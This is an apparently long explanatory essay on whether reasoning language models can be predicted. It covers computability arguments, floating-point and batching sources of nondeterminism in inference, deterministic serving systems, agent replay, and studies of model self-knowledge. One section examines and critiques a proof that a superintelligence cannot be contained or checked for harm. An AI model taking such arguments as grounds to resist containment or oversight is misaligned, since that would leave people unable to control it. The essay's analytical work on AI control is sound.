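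Computational irreducibility is also difficult to define well. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) explains why the obvious definition, that the only way to reach step n is to go through the previous steps, is too strict. A second program might pass through slightly different states and convert the last one into the right answer. The process would then fail the definition, even though the second program saved no work. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye allow for such near-copies in their definition. They prove that if a process is irreducible in their sense, no computation can reach its nth state faster than a simulation can. But Krumm and Müller say it isn't clear how many processes meet the definition.

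A related result, the time hierarchy theorem, shows that some problems need more time than others. For inputs of length n, for example, programs can solve some problems in roughly n² log² n steps that no program can solve in roughly n². Zwirn and Delahaye use this theorem to show that nobody can greatly speed up a universal program, which can simulate every other program. Some of the programs it simulates might still have large shortcuts.

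Results of this kind also apply only to methods that have to work for infinitely many inputs. For a single output, such as the millionth row of one pattern, the fastest program just prints the answer, though someone has to know the answer before they can write that program.

Krumm and Müller suspect, but haven't been able to prove, that a successful prediction usually has to include a nearly exact, step-by-step copy of the process it predicts, however long the prediction takes. In their example, a cook named John remembers his late wife one morning and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. They ask whether a computer could predict his breakfast without representing anything like that memory. If their conjecture is right, predicting a reflective mind would usually mean reproducing its reflections. This would still count as prediction, though it might take a great deal of computation.

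### Turing's surprises

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing discussed a version of this objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, mainly because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what to expect. He thought the objection relied on the common but mistaken assumption that someone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Premise 2 contains the same mistake if it assumes that a program's output is known because it is fixed.

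Elsewhere in the paper, Turing considered people who don't have the program. He had written a program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to a number they hadn't tried. Collecting all the replies in advance would take roughly 600 million years at two seconds each, because there are about 10^16 such numbers.

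Turing's program was deterministic, and nothing in his description suggests that it examined itself. Anyone with a copy could predict its replies by running it, but someone who saw only the replies might never be able to predict one. Turing used the program to answer the argument that human beings can't be machines because nobody can find complete laws for their behaviour. If observers can't find the laws of a program this small, failing to find laws for human behaviour doesn't show that none exist.

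### Do minds exceed algorithms?

A defender of the contrast between algorithms and minds could accept all of this and argue that human self-reflection is different because it isn't an algorithm. The best-known argument for this view is the one that Lucas built on Gödel's proof:

1. A machine has a definite set of rules and starting assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true correspond to the theorems of a formal system.
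2. If the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, and it can do simple arithmetic, then there is a formula that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in the system". Gödel showed that the system can't prove it.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the formula is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't. Since this works against any machine, no machine is a complete model of the mind.

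An engineer could add the unprovable formula to the machine's assumptions, but the improved machine would then have another formula it can't prove. The engineer could program the machine to keep adding such formulas automatically. Lucas replies that the enlarged system still has a formula it can't prove.

Turing had already discussed an earlier version of this argument. He noted that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person who outdoes one machine hasn't outdone all machines at once. Lucas responded that someone who believes the mind is a machine has to say which machine it is, and that he then only has to find something that machine can't do.

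The main objection is to step 3. Gödel's proof shows only that the formula is true if the system is consistent. In standard logic, an inconsistent system can prove every formula, including this one, which is then false. So to see that the formula is true, the person has to know that the system is consistent, and if the machine is a model of their mind, this means knowing that their own reasoning is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. But a suitable machine can prove that the formula is true if the machine is consistent, and a person who can't establish their own consistency knows no more than this.

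Lucas admitted that there is no absolute proof of the machine's consistency, and that at best we can say it is consistent provided that we are. He answered that people correct contradictions when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would accept anything. But correcting the contradictions you have found doesn't show that none are left. For example, Gottlob Frege spent years constructing a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

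The physicist Roger Penrose developed another version, and Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of it. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel formula for F′ is true. But F′ can't prove this formula, so F doesn't capture all of my reasoning. This version assumes I know that my reasoning is sound, which is an even stronger assumption than consistency.

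Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, concludes that Gödel's theorems alone don't show that the mind isn't a machine. He also argues that the arithmetic Lucas would need to outdo every machine is inconsistent. Gödel thought his theorems were relevant to the question but, as the philosopher Peter Koellner notes, didn't claim they settled it.

Even if Lucas were right, his argument wouldn't help show that reasoning models are unpredictable. His conclusion is about which formulas a mind can recognise as true, and someone could recognise more truths than any machine and still be easy to predict. It also applies only to minds that aren't algorithms, which excludes reasoning models.

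### Models with fixed weights and a token limit

The halting problem arises because some programs can run forever. A language model with fixed weights and a token limit always halts, because it generates one token at a time and each token takes a finite amount of arithmetic. If the limit is 10,000 tokens, it stops after at most 10,000 steps. Any text it writes to check its earlier reasoning counts toward the same limit, so self-checking can't prevent it from halting.

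Anyone with the weights, the settings and the prompt can therefore find the output by running a copy (setting aside practical problems with exact re-runs, which come from how computers carry out the arithmetic). This counts as prediction if the copy runs on faster hardware or finishes before the original starts. So premise 2 is right about a model like this, as long as "possible to predict" includes running a copy.

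Questions about all possible prompts are much harder in practice. Suppose we want to know whether some 1,000-token prompt will make a model print a certain password. This question is decidable, because there are only finitely many prompts to test. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 possible prompts, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Nobody will ever be able to test them all.

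For some prompts, we can clearly forecast a model's output with less computation than running it would take. For example, we don't need to run a good model to predict its answer to "What is the capital of France?" There may be no such shortcut for a long and unfamiliar calculation, but none of these theorems proves that for a particular model, because Lloyd's theorem is about methods that work for all deciders and the time hierarchy theorem is about problems with infinitely many inputs.

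Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to know little about what was happening inside it but still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He thought this would be most true in the later stages of teaching a machine with a well-tried design. Developers who test a model on thousands of prompts are in a similar position, because they can learn what it usually does without being able to trace how it does it.

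The halting problem can arise again if the model is part of a larger system. An agent that writes and runs its own programs without a time limit could start searching for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and perhaps nobody would know whether the whole system will ever stop. If the operator shuts everything down after an hour, the system is again certain to halt, but its behaviour may still depend on inputs that nobody has in advance, such as tomorrow's emails.

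### Is it impossible to contain a superintelligence?

Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) argue that computability theory makes it impossible to contain a superintelligence. They define containment as a strategy that stops a machine from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a checker, Harm(R, D), that determines whether program R will harm humans on input D.

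Their proof shows that this checker would solve the halting problem. Any program T can be run on any input I in isolation from the outside world, so that running it can't hurt anyone. A second program could run T on I in this way and then, if T finishes, perform an action that harms humans. This second program is harmful exactly when T halts on I. A checker that always recognised harmful programs could therefore determine whether any program halts, which is impossible.

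This is a valid proof that no checker can identify every harmful program without ever being wrong. The proof doesn't depend on intelligence or self-reflection, since the program in it only has to run another program and then do one harmful thing. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI can't be contained, acknowledges that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

To connect the proof to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input, and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. An ordinary laptop with enough memory can also simulate any program. A machine that can simulate every program does not necessarily carry out every program it receives. If it simulated harmful programs but never acted on them, it would be harmless for every input, and a checker for that machine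 could correctly report "harmless" every time.

The proof also fails if the machine has a time limit. If the operator stops the machine after a fixed number of steps, the harmful action happens only if T finishes early enough, and anyone can check that by running T for the same number of steps. Predicting harm would still be extremely difficult in practice, because whether harm occurs depends on how people and the rest of the world respond to what the machine does. The proof avoids this difficulty by treating harm as a single command in the program.

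The definition of containment is also strict, because it requires the strategy to allow everything harmless. A more cautious strategy could block every action it can't show to be safe. Alfonseca and colleagues object that restrictions on programs and inputs would make a superintelligence useless for problems such as epidemics and climate change, which require information about the whole world. They may be right, but this objection is about how useful a contained system would be, and it doesn't follow from the halting problem.

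They also note that people run billions of programs every day without proof that the programs are safe, and are confident for practical purposes that a phone app won't start a nuclear war. They don't think the same confidence would obviously be justified for a superintelligence, and they accept that computability theory can't answer that question.

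## Where chance enters a language model's output, and when a run can be repeated

People who send a language model the same prompt twice often get two different texts, so running a copy of the model may not reveal the original's output. Part of this variation is deliberate, because the program uses pseudo-random numbers to choose between likely tokens. The rest comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic and can appear even after a user turns the random choice off.

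### Choosing the next token

The network first calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) ÷ (the sum of e^(z(j)/T) over all tokens j)

Here z(i) is the score of token i and T is the temperature. The exponentials are positive, and dividing each by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the text so far is "She drank a cup of", and the vocabulary contains only "tea", "coffee" and "cocoa", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. The probability of "tea" is 7.389 ÷ 11.107 = 0.665. At a temperature of 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, which widens the gaps between them and raises the probability of "tea" to 0.867.

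| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Draws that select it | Probability at T = 0.5 | Draws that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2 | 0.665 | 0 to 0.665 | 0.867 | 0 to 0.867 |
| coffee | 1 | 0.245 | 0.665 to 0.910 | 0.117 | 0.867 to 0.984 |
| cocoa | 0 | 0.090 | 0.910 to 1 | 0.016 | 0.984 to 1 |

The program draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. If the draw is 0.70, the next token is "coffee" at a temperature of 1 and "tea" at a temperature of 0.5.

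Temperature affects how much more likely the top token is than the others, but never which token is most likely. At a temperature of 2, "tea" has a probability of 0.506. At 0.1, it is about 22,000 times as likely as "coffee". At zero the formula would divide by zero, so programs skip the draw and take the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Many programs also discard unlikely tokens before they draw. A setting called top-p, for example, keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen total. If the total is 0.95 and the temperature is 0.5, "tea" and "coffee" together reach 0.984, so the program discards "cocoa".

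The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator. A toy generator could multiply the previous number by 21, add 7, keep the final two digits and put a decimal point in front of them. Starting from a seed of 3, it calculates 21 × 3 + 7 = 70, then 21 × 70 + 7 = 1,477, and so on. The first four draws are 0.70, 0.77, 0.24 and 0.11. Anyone who starts from 3 gets the same draws in the same order. This generator starts to repeat after 100 draws, but real ones produce far more before repeating.

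### What fixes the text

Suppose two runs use the same weights, prompt, settings and seed, and their arithmetic gives exactly the same results. Both runs calculate the same probabilities for the first token and use the same random draw, so they choose the same token. Each run then adds that token to the prompt and repeats the process, so the outputs match to the end. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of step-by-step argument in a computer-checked proof.

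The program therefore remains deterministic even when the temperature is above zero or the model writes a chain of thought. If a reasoning model writes that one of its earlier steps was wrong, that sentence comes from the same calculations and the same list of draws as the rest of the text. A second run with everything unchanged will produce the same sentence in the same place.

Some programs take their random numbers from a physical source, such as electrical noise in a circuit. No seed can reproduce those numbers, so repeating the run would require a record of every draw. A more common obstacle is that customers of commercial services can't control all the settings. *Causal Agent Replay* notes that some of the most advanced models may not accept a temperature setting.

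"Exact arithmetic" is the hardest condition to meet, because computers round numbers, and on a busy server the rounding can differ from one run to the next.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers that aren't integers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the exact result, 1,004, to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4 = 8, the next sum is 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The total depends on the order of addition, even though the computer follows its rules correctly both times.

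*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an extreme example. It takes eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, shuffles them 10,000 times and adds them up each time. The computer produces 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

Language models usually work with 16-bit numbers because these take up less memory and allow faster calculations than 32-bit ones. One popular 16-bit format, BF16, has 7 binary digits for the fractional part of a number, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format FP32, so the next number after 1 in BF16 is about 1.0078. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) illustrate the effect by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is too small by itself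 to make the sum round up. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

A model performs an enormous number of additions like these to produce one token. The errors are tiny and usually don't change which token is most probable, but they can when the top two tokens have almost the same score.

### How other people's requests change the result

A popular explanation for the variation is that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, split a sum among many small processing units that finish in an unpredictable order. If the chip added each unit's result as soon as it arrived, the order of addition would vary by chance.

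Thinking Machines Lab argues that this isn't the main cause. Its post describes a test that multiplies the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and gets exactly the same result each time. Programmers can split a sum among many units and still combine the parts in a fixed order, and the calculations that language models use to produce text almost always work this way.

The main cause is the number of requests that the server handles together. Processing one request at a time would leave much of a GPU idle, so servers combine requests from many users into a batch. The software can give each of the GPU's processing units a complete sum when the batch is large, but a small batch doesn't have enough sums to keep every unit busy. It may then be faster to split each sum, for example by adding a hundred numbers as five groups of twenty. Splitting changes the order of addition and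 therefore the rounding.

In another of the lab's tests, a GPU calculated the first row of a large table on its own, then calculated it again along with 2,047 other rows. The other rows have no mathematical effect on the first, yet entries in that row differed by as much as 1,669 between the two calculations. Each entry was a sum of 4,096 terms, some close to a million in size. Rerunning the test on the same GPU should reproduce the discrepancy.

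Such a server is deterministic, because it would produce the same outputs every time if given exactly the same requests in the same batches. But a user can't control other people's requests, and so can't count on getting the same output from the same request. The content of those other requests doesn't leak into the answer, but their number alone can change the rounding.

### The same prompt 1,000 times

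To find out how much the text varies, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the date of Feynman's birth. At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City". The 992 then diverged from one another at later tokens.

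The engineers then replaced the parts of the software in which the order of addition depended on the batch size. They call the new versions batch-invariant, because a request gets the same result in any batch. One of the changes concerns attention, the step in which the network combines information from earlier tokens. The usual software divides these tokens among several units and chooses the number of groups to keep the chip busy, so it might split 1,000 tokens into four groups of 250. The new version fixes the group size at 256, which gives three groups of 256 and one of 232, so the boundaries stay in the same places.

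With the new software, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts. The batch-invariant version took 55 seconds at first and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention step. The engineers said they hadn't put much effort into making it faster.

This result counts against the proposal by Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues that unrepeatable runs might be a basis for lifelike autonomy. The variation came from how the server grouped its work, and it disappeared when the engineers fixed the order of addition, without changing the model's weights. The prompt gave the model no reason to examine its own thoughts.

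Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found similar variation across the 1,319 school-level problems in the test set of GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. They gave the problems to a model eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once, with greedy decoding throughout. The change in load altered the text of 790 solutions (60%) for a Qwen model with 30 billion weights and 484 for a Llama model with 70 billion. The final answer changed on only 33 problems for the Qwen model and 16 for the Llama model.

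### Different chips and different number formats

Rounding depends on hardware as well as batch size, and researchers often have to use different hardware when they try to reproduce each other's results. Yuan and colleagues tested four models in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The number of GPUs affects rounding because each one adds up part of a sum before they combine their results.

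The researchers measured each model's accuracy on AIME'24, a benchmark of 30 competition mathematics problems, in every configuration using greedy decoding and BF16. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from their average, was 9.15 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, and 1.71 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model of the same size. In 32-bit arithmetic, the reasoning model's accuracy was the same in all 12 configurations.

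AIME'24 is so small that one problem is worth 3.3 points, so a deviation of 9.15 points is less than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the deviations were only 1.04 points for the reasoning model and 0.83 for the other model. But in BF16, the text of the reasoning model's solutions differed somewhere between configurations on more than 90% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The FP32 results also weren't perfectly stable on every benchmark.

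The researchers looked at the probabilities at the point where two solutions separated. In one configuration, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the first solution continued with "know" and the second with "have", which led by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

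Rounding can also affect random sampling. In the earlier example, a draw of 0.6652 is so close to the boundary between "tea" and "coffee" that a small rounding difference could change the choice. Still, as with the million coin tosses, the average over many sampled runs can be repeatable even if the individual results aren't, which makes it more stable than a single greedy run. When Yuan and colleagues ran the 7B reasoning model 64 times on each AIME'24 problem at a temperature of 0.7, its average accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 0.37 points across six configurations. That is much smaller than the 9.15 points for greedy runs, although the comparison isn't exact because the sampling tests didn't vary the type of GPU.

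Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran one prompt at a time on one GPU to remove the effects of batching and hardware. They compared two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. FP16 covers a smaller range of numbers than BF16 but keeps 10 binary digits of the fraction instead of 7. A company might use BF16 on one server and FP16 on another just because the servers' software has different default settings.

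Repeated runs in the same format were identical. Changing the format changed the text from greedy decoding for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the benchmark. For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, the texts differed on 59 of 100 GSM8K problems. The differences disappeared when both runs used 32-bit arithmetic.

They also worked out that the formats will disagree exactly when switching raises another token's score, relative to the top token's, by more than the gap between them. For example, if the scores are 2.00 and 1.97, and switching lowers the first by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02, they become 1.98 and 1.99, and the order reverses. For TinyLlama, switching formats typically changed a score by about 0.026, so it could reverse a gap of 0.03 but not a gap of 5.

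The experiments supported this. At the points where TinyLlama's texts diverged, the median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases BF16 gave the two tokens equal scores. For prompts on which both formats produced the same text, the median gap at comparable points was 5.9. The accumulated rounding errors inside the network were about the same size in both groups.

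The risky steps are easy to identify, so Du and colleagues tried repairing only those. When the gap was below 0.001, at roughly 1% of steps, their program repeated the network's final calculation in 32-bit arithmetic. This raised the share of GSM8K problems with identical texts from 41% to 63% and slowed the program by less than 4%. Repairing every step was slower and gave 60%, because it also changed some choices on which the formats had already agreed. The method stopped helping once the server processed eight or more requests together.

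### Why longer texts are harder to repeat

Suppose that at each token there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that rounding will make a run choose differently from a reference run. This figure is an assumption to make the arithmetic simple. The chance that a text of n tokens stays identical is then (1 − 0.0001)^n:

| Length in tokens | Runs that stay identical |
|---|---|
| 200 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
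| 32,768 | 4% |

A short answer from a chatbot might have 200 tokens, while a reasoning model can easily write 10,000 before it answers. The last row shows the limit Yuan and colleagues set for their reasoning models.

In practice, the risk that rounding changes the choice of token is close to zero at most tokens and much higher at near-ties, such as the choice between "Queens" and "New York City". The chance that two runs agree throughout is the product of their chances of agreeing at each token. When the individual risks are small, this is roughly e^(−R), where R is the sum of the risks. A long text with no near-ties could therefore be easier to repeat than a short one with several, though in a longer text there are usually more points at which rounding can change a choice.

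In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured what happens after a token choice changes. They used a Llama model to generate 350 answers of 512 tokens each, first one at a time and then on a server that received six requests per second. Usually hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched completely. After the first difference, most answers differed again almost immediately. This measure compares tokens position by position, so it can exaggerate the difference in meaning. An extra word in one answer shifts every later token, even if both answers make the same points.

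A double pendulum's error grows from the first moment, but two runs of a language model can have slightly different scores at every step and still produce exactly the same text. Differences too small to change the order of the tokens don't affect which one is chosen. Once a near-tie goes the other way in one run, the two runs continue from different texts.

Reasoning models are more exposed because they write more and seem to reach more near-ties between the top two tokens. Du and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models of the same size and found that the reasoning models' texts agreed between formats 10 to 15 percentage points less often. The gap between their top two scores also fell below the repair threshold 1.7 times as often. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two tokens were often nearly tied in reasoning models.

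This gives limited support to the idea that models become less predictable when they reason. On an ordinary server, a reasoning model is less likely to produce exactly the same text twice. But the explanation applies whether or not the model is examining its own reasoning, and a long story with as many near-ties would be equally hard to repeat. In 32-bit arithmetic, the same models can write the same long chains of thought with far less variation.

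### Servers that give repeatable results

Yuan and colleagues report that using 32-bit arithmetic for everything roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs. They suggest storing the weights in 16 bits and converting each one to 32 bits just before using it. This method needed 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version, and fewer than 3.4% of texts differed between configurations. The method makes rounding errors much smaller, so they change fewer choices, but it doesn't guarantee identical results.

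Batch-invariant software keeps the rounding errors but guarantees that they are the same each time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models on servers, adopted this approach later in September 2025. Its main competitor, vLLM, added a similar mode.

Companies have a commercial reason to want this. In reinforcement learning, which is how developers train most reasoning models, one program generates answers and another calculates how to adjust the weights. If the two programs round differently, they calculate different probabilities for the model's answers, and training can fail. Xin and colleagues reproduced such a failure with a small reasoning model. Its reward, the score it received for correct answers, fell from 0.733 to 0.436 over about 200 training steps. When both programs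 did exactly the same arithmetic, the reward kept rising and reached 0.843. Thinking Machines Lab found that a mathematical correction for the mismatch can also prevent the collapse.

The early deterministic modes were slow. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second in its normal mode. When one request needed a repeatable answer, the server had to switch all 11 to the deterministic mode, and output fell to 415 tokens per second. In their alternative, the server generates tokens quickly, then checks them in groups using a calculation that always adds in the same order. If the check gives a different token, the server returns to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no such correction. Requests that don't need repeatable answers can skip the check.

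*CoRun* (2026) takes a simpler approach. It pads each batch with dummy entries so that the batch always has the same shape and the software doesn't need to change how it adds.

Xin and colleagues instead keep most of the fast software but fix the values it uses to choose between ways of adding numbers. They tune these values for the expected traffic before the server starts. Across the models and servers in their main tests, the time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM.

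They also tested random sampling by generating 512 solutions with each of three models, using fixed seeds and a temperature of 1, and then repeating them in different batches. All 512 were identical for every model, down to the last bit of the calculated probabilities. SGLang's deterministic mode failed a related test. Its seeded outputs changed whenever another request in the same batch used greedy decoding or top-p, although they were stable if all the requests used ordinary sampling.

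Qin and colleagues found other gaps in the existing modes. They checked whether the complete list of next-token scores stayed the same when they changed the batch, how the server divided the prompt, or whether it reused calculations from earlier requests. They also compared the scores from reading a finished text all at once with those from producing it token by token. With a Llama model, three of the four deterministic settings they tried passed every comparison. With Google's Gemma 3, all four failed some comparisons of every type. Many of these differences would be too small to change the text, and Qin and colleagues don't consider all of them faults, since the developers may not have intended to cover every case.

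Their own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. A mathematical proof also shows that a request's scores depend only on its text so far, as long as the model, hardware and software stay the same. The proof assumes that certain components, such as the compiler that translates the code for the GPU, work correctly. Vosti runs on only one GPU at a time and is slower than competing systems in their normal modes.

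These systems show that exact repetition is possible even with sampling, batching and long chains of thought, but only under certain conditions. Detent's outputs match only on the same type of deployment with the same fixed values, and Vosti's proof doesn't cover a change of number format, compiler or chip. A provider that replaces its GPUs may therefore change some of its model's answers even if the weights stay the same. A repeatable system can also give the same wrong answer every time. Qin and colleagues point out that a program that always outputs zeros would satisfy their definition.

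### Replaying the run of an agent

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a calendar or a program that runs code. The software around the model carries out each action the model requests and adds the result to the model's input. These results can change even if the user's instructions don't.

Suppose someone asks an agent to book the cheapest train to Edinburgh. On Monday, the railway's website lists a £42 seat on the 9:15. On Tuesday, that train is full and the cheapest seat costs £57, so the agent stops to ask whether the price is acceptable. Even a server that always produced the same output from the same input wouldn't make the two runs match, because the model received different text. Runs can also differ because the agent checks a clock or because several searches finish in a different order.

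*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) borrows a method from debugging tools. The system records every input that could vary between runs, then reruns the predictable parts of the program and supplies the recorded inputs at the right moments. It records the model's responses as inputs too, because hosted models don't give repeatable results even at a temperature of zero. A model run locally, with one request at a time and a fixed seed, did replay exactly.

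*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a way to match recorded responses to requests. For each call to the model, the system calculates a short code from the entire request, including the messages, the model's name and the descriptions of its tools, and stores the response under that code. During a replay, the same request produces the same code, so the system returns the stored response. It handles tool calls the same way, using the tool's name and the details of the request. A strict mode catches anything that bypasses the recording. For example, if part of the agent's program reads the computer's clock directly, the replay fails and identifies the step responsible.

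This kind of replay can show what an agent did and what information it had at each step. It can't show that the model would do the same again, because the model doesn't run during the replay. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agents, offers several types of replay and specifies what each guarantees. Some only inspect the recording, while another runs the agent's program again with stored responses from the model and its tools. None guarantees that a call to a model on someone else's server can be repeated exactly. Sending the same prompt next month "is a new experiment", because the provider may have changed the model in the meantime.

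Testing a modified agent is harder. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent uses its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenters supply the tools' responses. If a live rerun turns out differently, the cause may be the agent or the world. In a controlled replay, the cause can only be the agent, but a list of old responses may not be enough. The recording might contain Monday's trains when the modified agent asks about Wednesday's. The experimenters need either a rule for requests that have no recorded response or a simulated railway that can handle new requests. If they use a simulation, they also have to reset it between runs, because the first run may book the last seat.

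A complete recording can also be a privacy risk, because it may contain passwords, messages and personal details that the agent saw. *Chronicle* (2026), a system for testing agents with recorded runs, removes sensitive values before it saves anything, but this may make it impossible to run the model again on exactly the same text. If the recording replaces a customer's account number with a placeholder, the model will receive different tokens and could produce a different answer, even on a server with exact arithmetic.

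## Whether language models can judge their own knowledge and detect their own internal states

Premise 3 is that reasoning models reason about their own reasoning. To do that, a model would need at least the monitoring half of metacognition, which is the ability to estimate how likely it is to be right or detect what is happening inside it as it works. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence of this ability. Training text contains many descriptions of people's doubts and thoughts, so a model may write "I'm not sure about this step" only because people write such things in similar places. Researchers have therefore tried to design tests that a model can't pass by imitation alone.

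### Calibration and sensitivity

Suppose a model answers 100 quiz questions, reports 80% confidence in each answer, and gets 80 right. Its confidence is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the model is right. But its confidence does not help identify the 20 wrong answers, because it is the same for every answer. The model has no sensitivity, which is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

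Another model might also get 80 out of 100 right, but report 99% confidence for each right answer and 95% for each wrong one. Its average confidence is 98.2%, so it is badly overconfident, but anyone who knew the pattern could pick out every mistake. Sensitivity is better evidence of monitoring than calibration is, because a model that knew only its average score could be perfectly calibrated on a quiz by reporting that score as its confidence in every answer.

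A common measure of sensitivity, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the first model and 1 for the second.

The AUROC also depends on how good the model is at the task itself. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate this ability from the ability to judge one's own answers. For example, suppose a listener has to say whether a faint tone was present. The evidence from their ears varies randomly from trial to trial, but its average is higher when there is a tone than when there isn't. The distance between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation of the evidence, is called d′. The larger d′ is, the less the evidence in the two cases overlaps, and the more often the listener can be right.

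The listener can use the same evidence to judge their own answer, because evidence far from the dividing line between "yes" and "no" is more likely to have led to the right answer. We can therefore calculate from d′ how well confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones if it used all that evidence. Meta-d′ reverses this calculation. It is the d′ that would produce the separation we observe if confidence used all the evidence.

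Suppose a model has a d′ of 1.5 and a meta-d′ of 0.9. If it favours neither answer, a d′ of 1.5 means that it gets about 77% of two-choice questions right. A d′ of 0.9 would mean about 67%. The model's confidence therefore separates its right and wrong answers only as well as we would expect from a model that gets 67% right and whose confidence uses all the evidence behind its answers. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6, which means that some of the evidence behind the answers hasn't reached the confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 means that all of it has. A ratio above 1 means that the confidence uses information the answer didn't, as when someone presses the wrong button and realises it immediately.

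Liu and colleagues report ratios of roughly 0.62 to 0.92 from a study by Dai that asked models to state their confidence. Wang and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities instead and got ratios of roughly 0.85 to 1.05. This might mean models lose information when they turn their uncertainty into a written number, but the studies used different models and questions. The scale may be part of the problem. When Dai asked for a number from 0 to 100, more than 75% of responses fell on three values, and a scale from 0 to 20 gave consistently better results.

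The choice of measure can also change which model looks best. According to Liu and colleagues, Cacioli found that AUROC ranked models in exactly the opposite order from meta-d′/d′.

### Predicting success on a task

A model's confidence estimate is most useful before a task, while there is still time to decline the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models 1,140 short programming tasks and asked them to estimate their probability of success before each attempt. They turned off the reasoning models' hidden chain of thought so that the models couldn't solve a task before giving the estimate.

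Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they wouldn't. More capable GPT and Llama models were no better at this than weaker ones. Claude models improved as they became more capable, although most had a lower AUROC than several of the GPT and Llama models.

In the next experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. Each job was a programming task that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every job would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the jobs it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. Each model could see its earlier jobs and their results.

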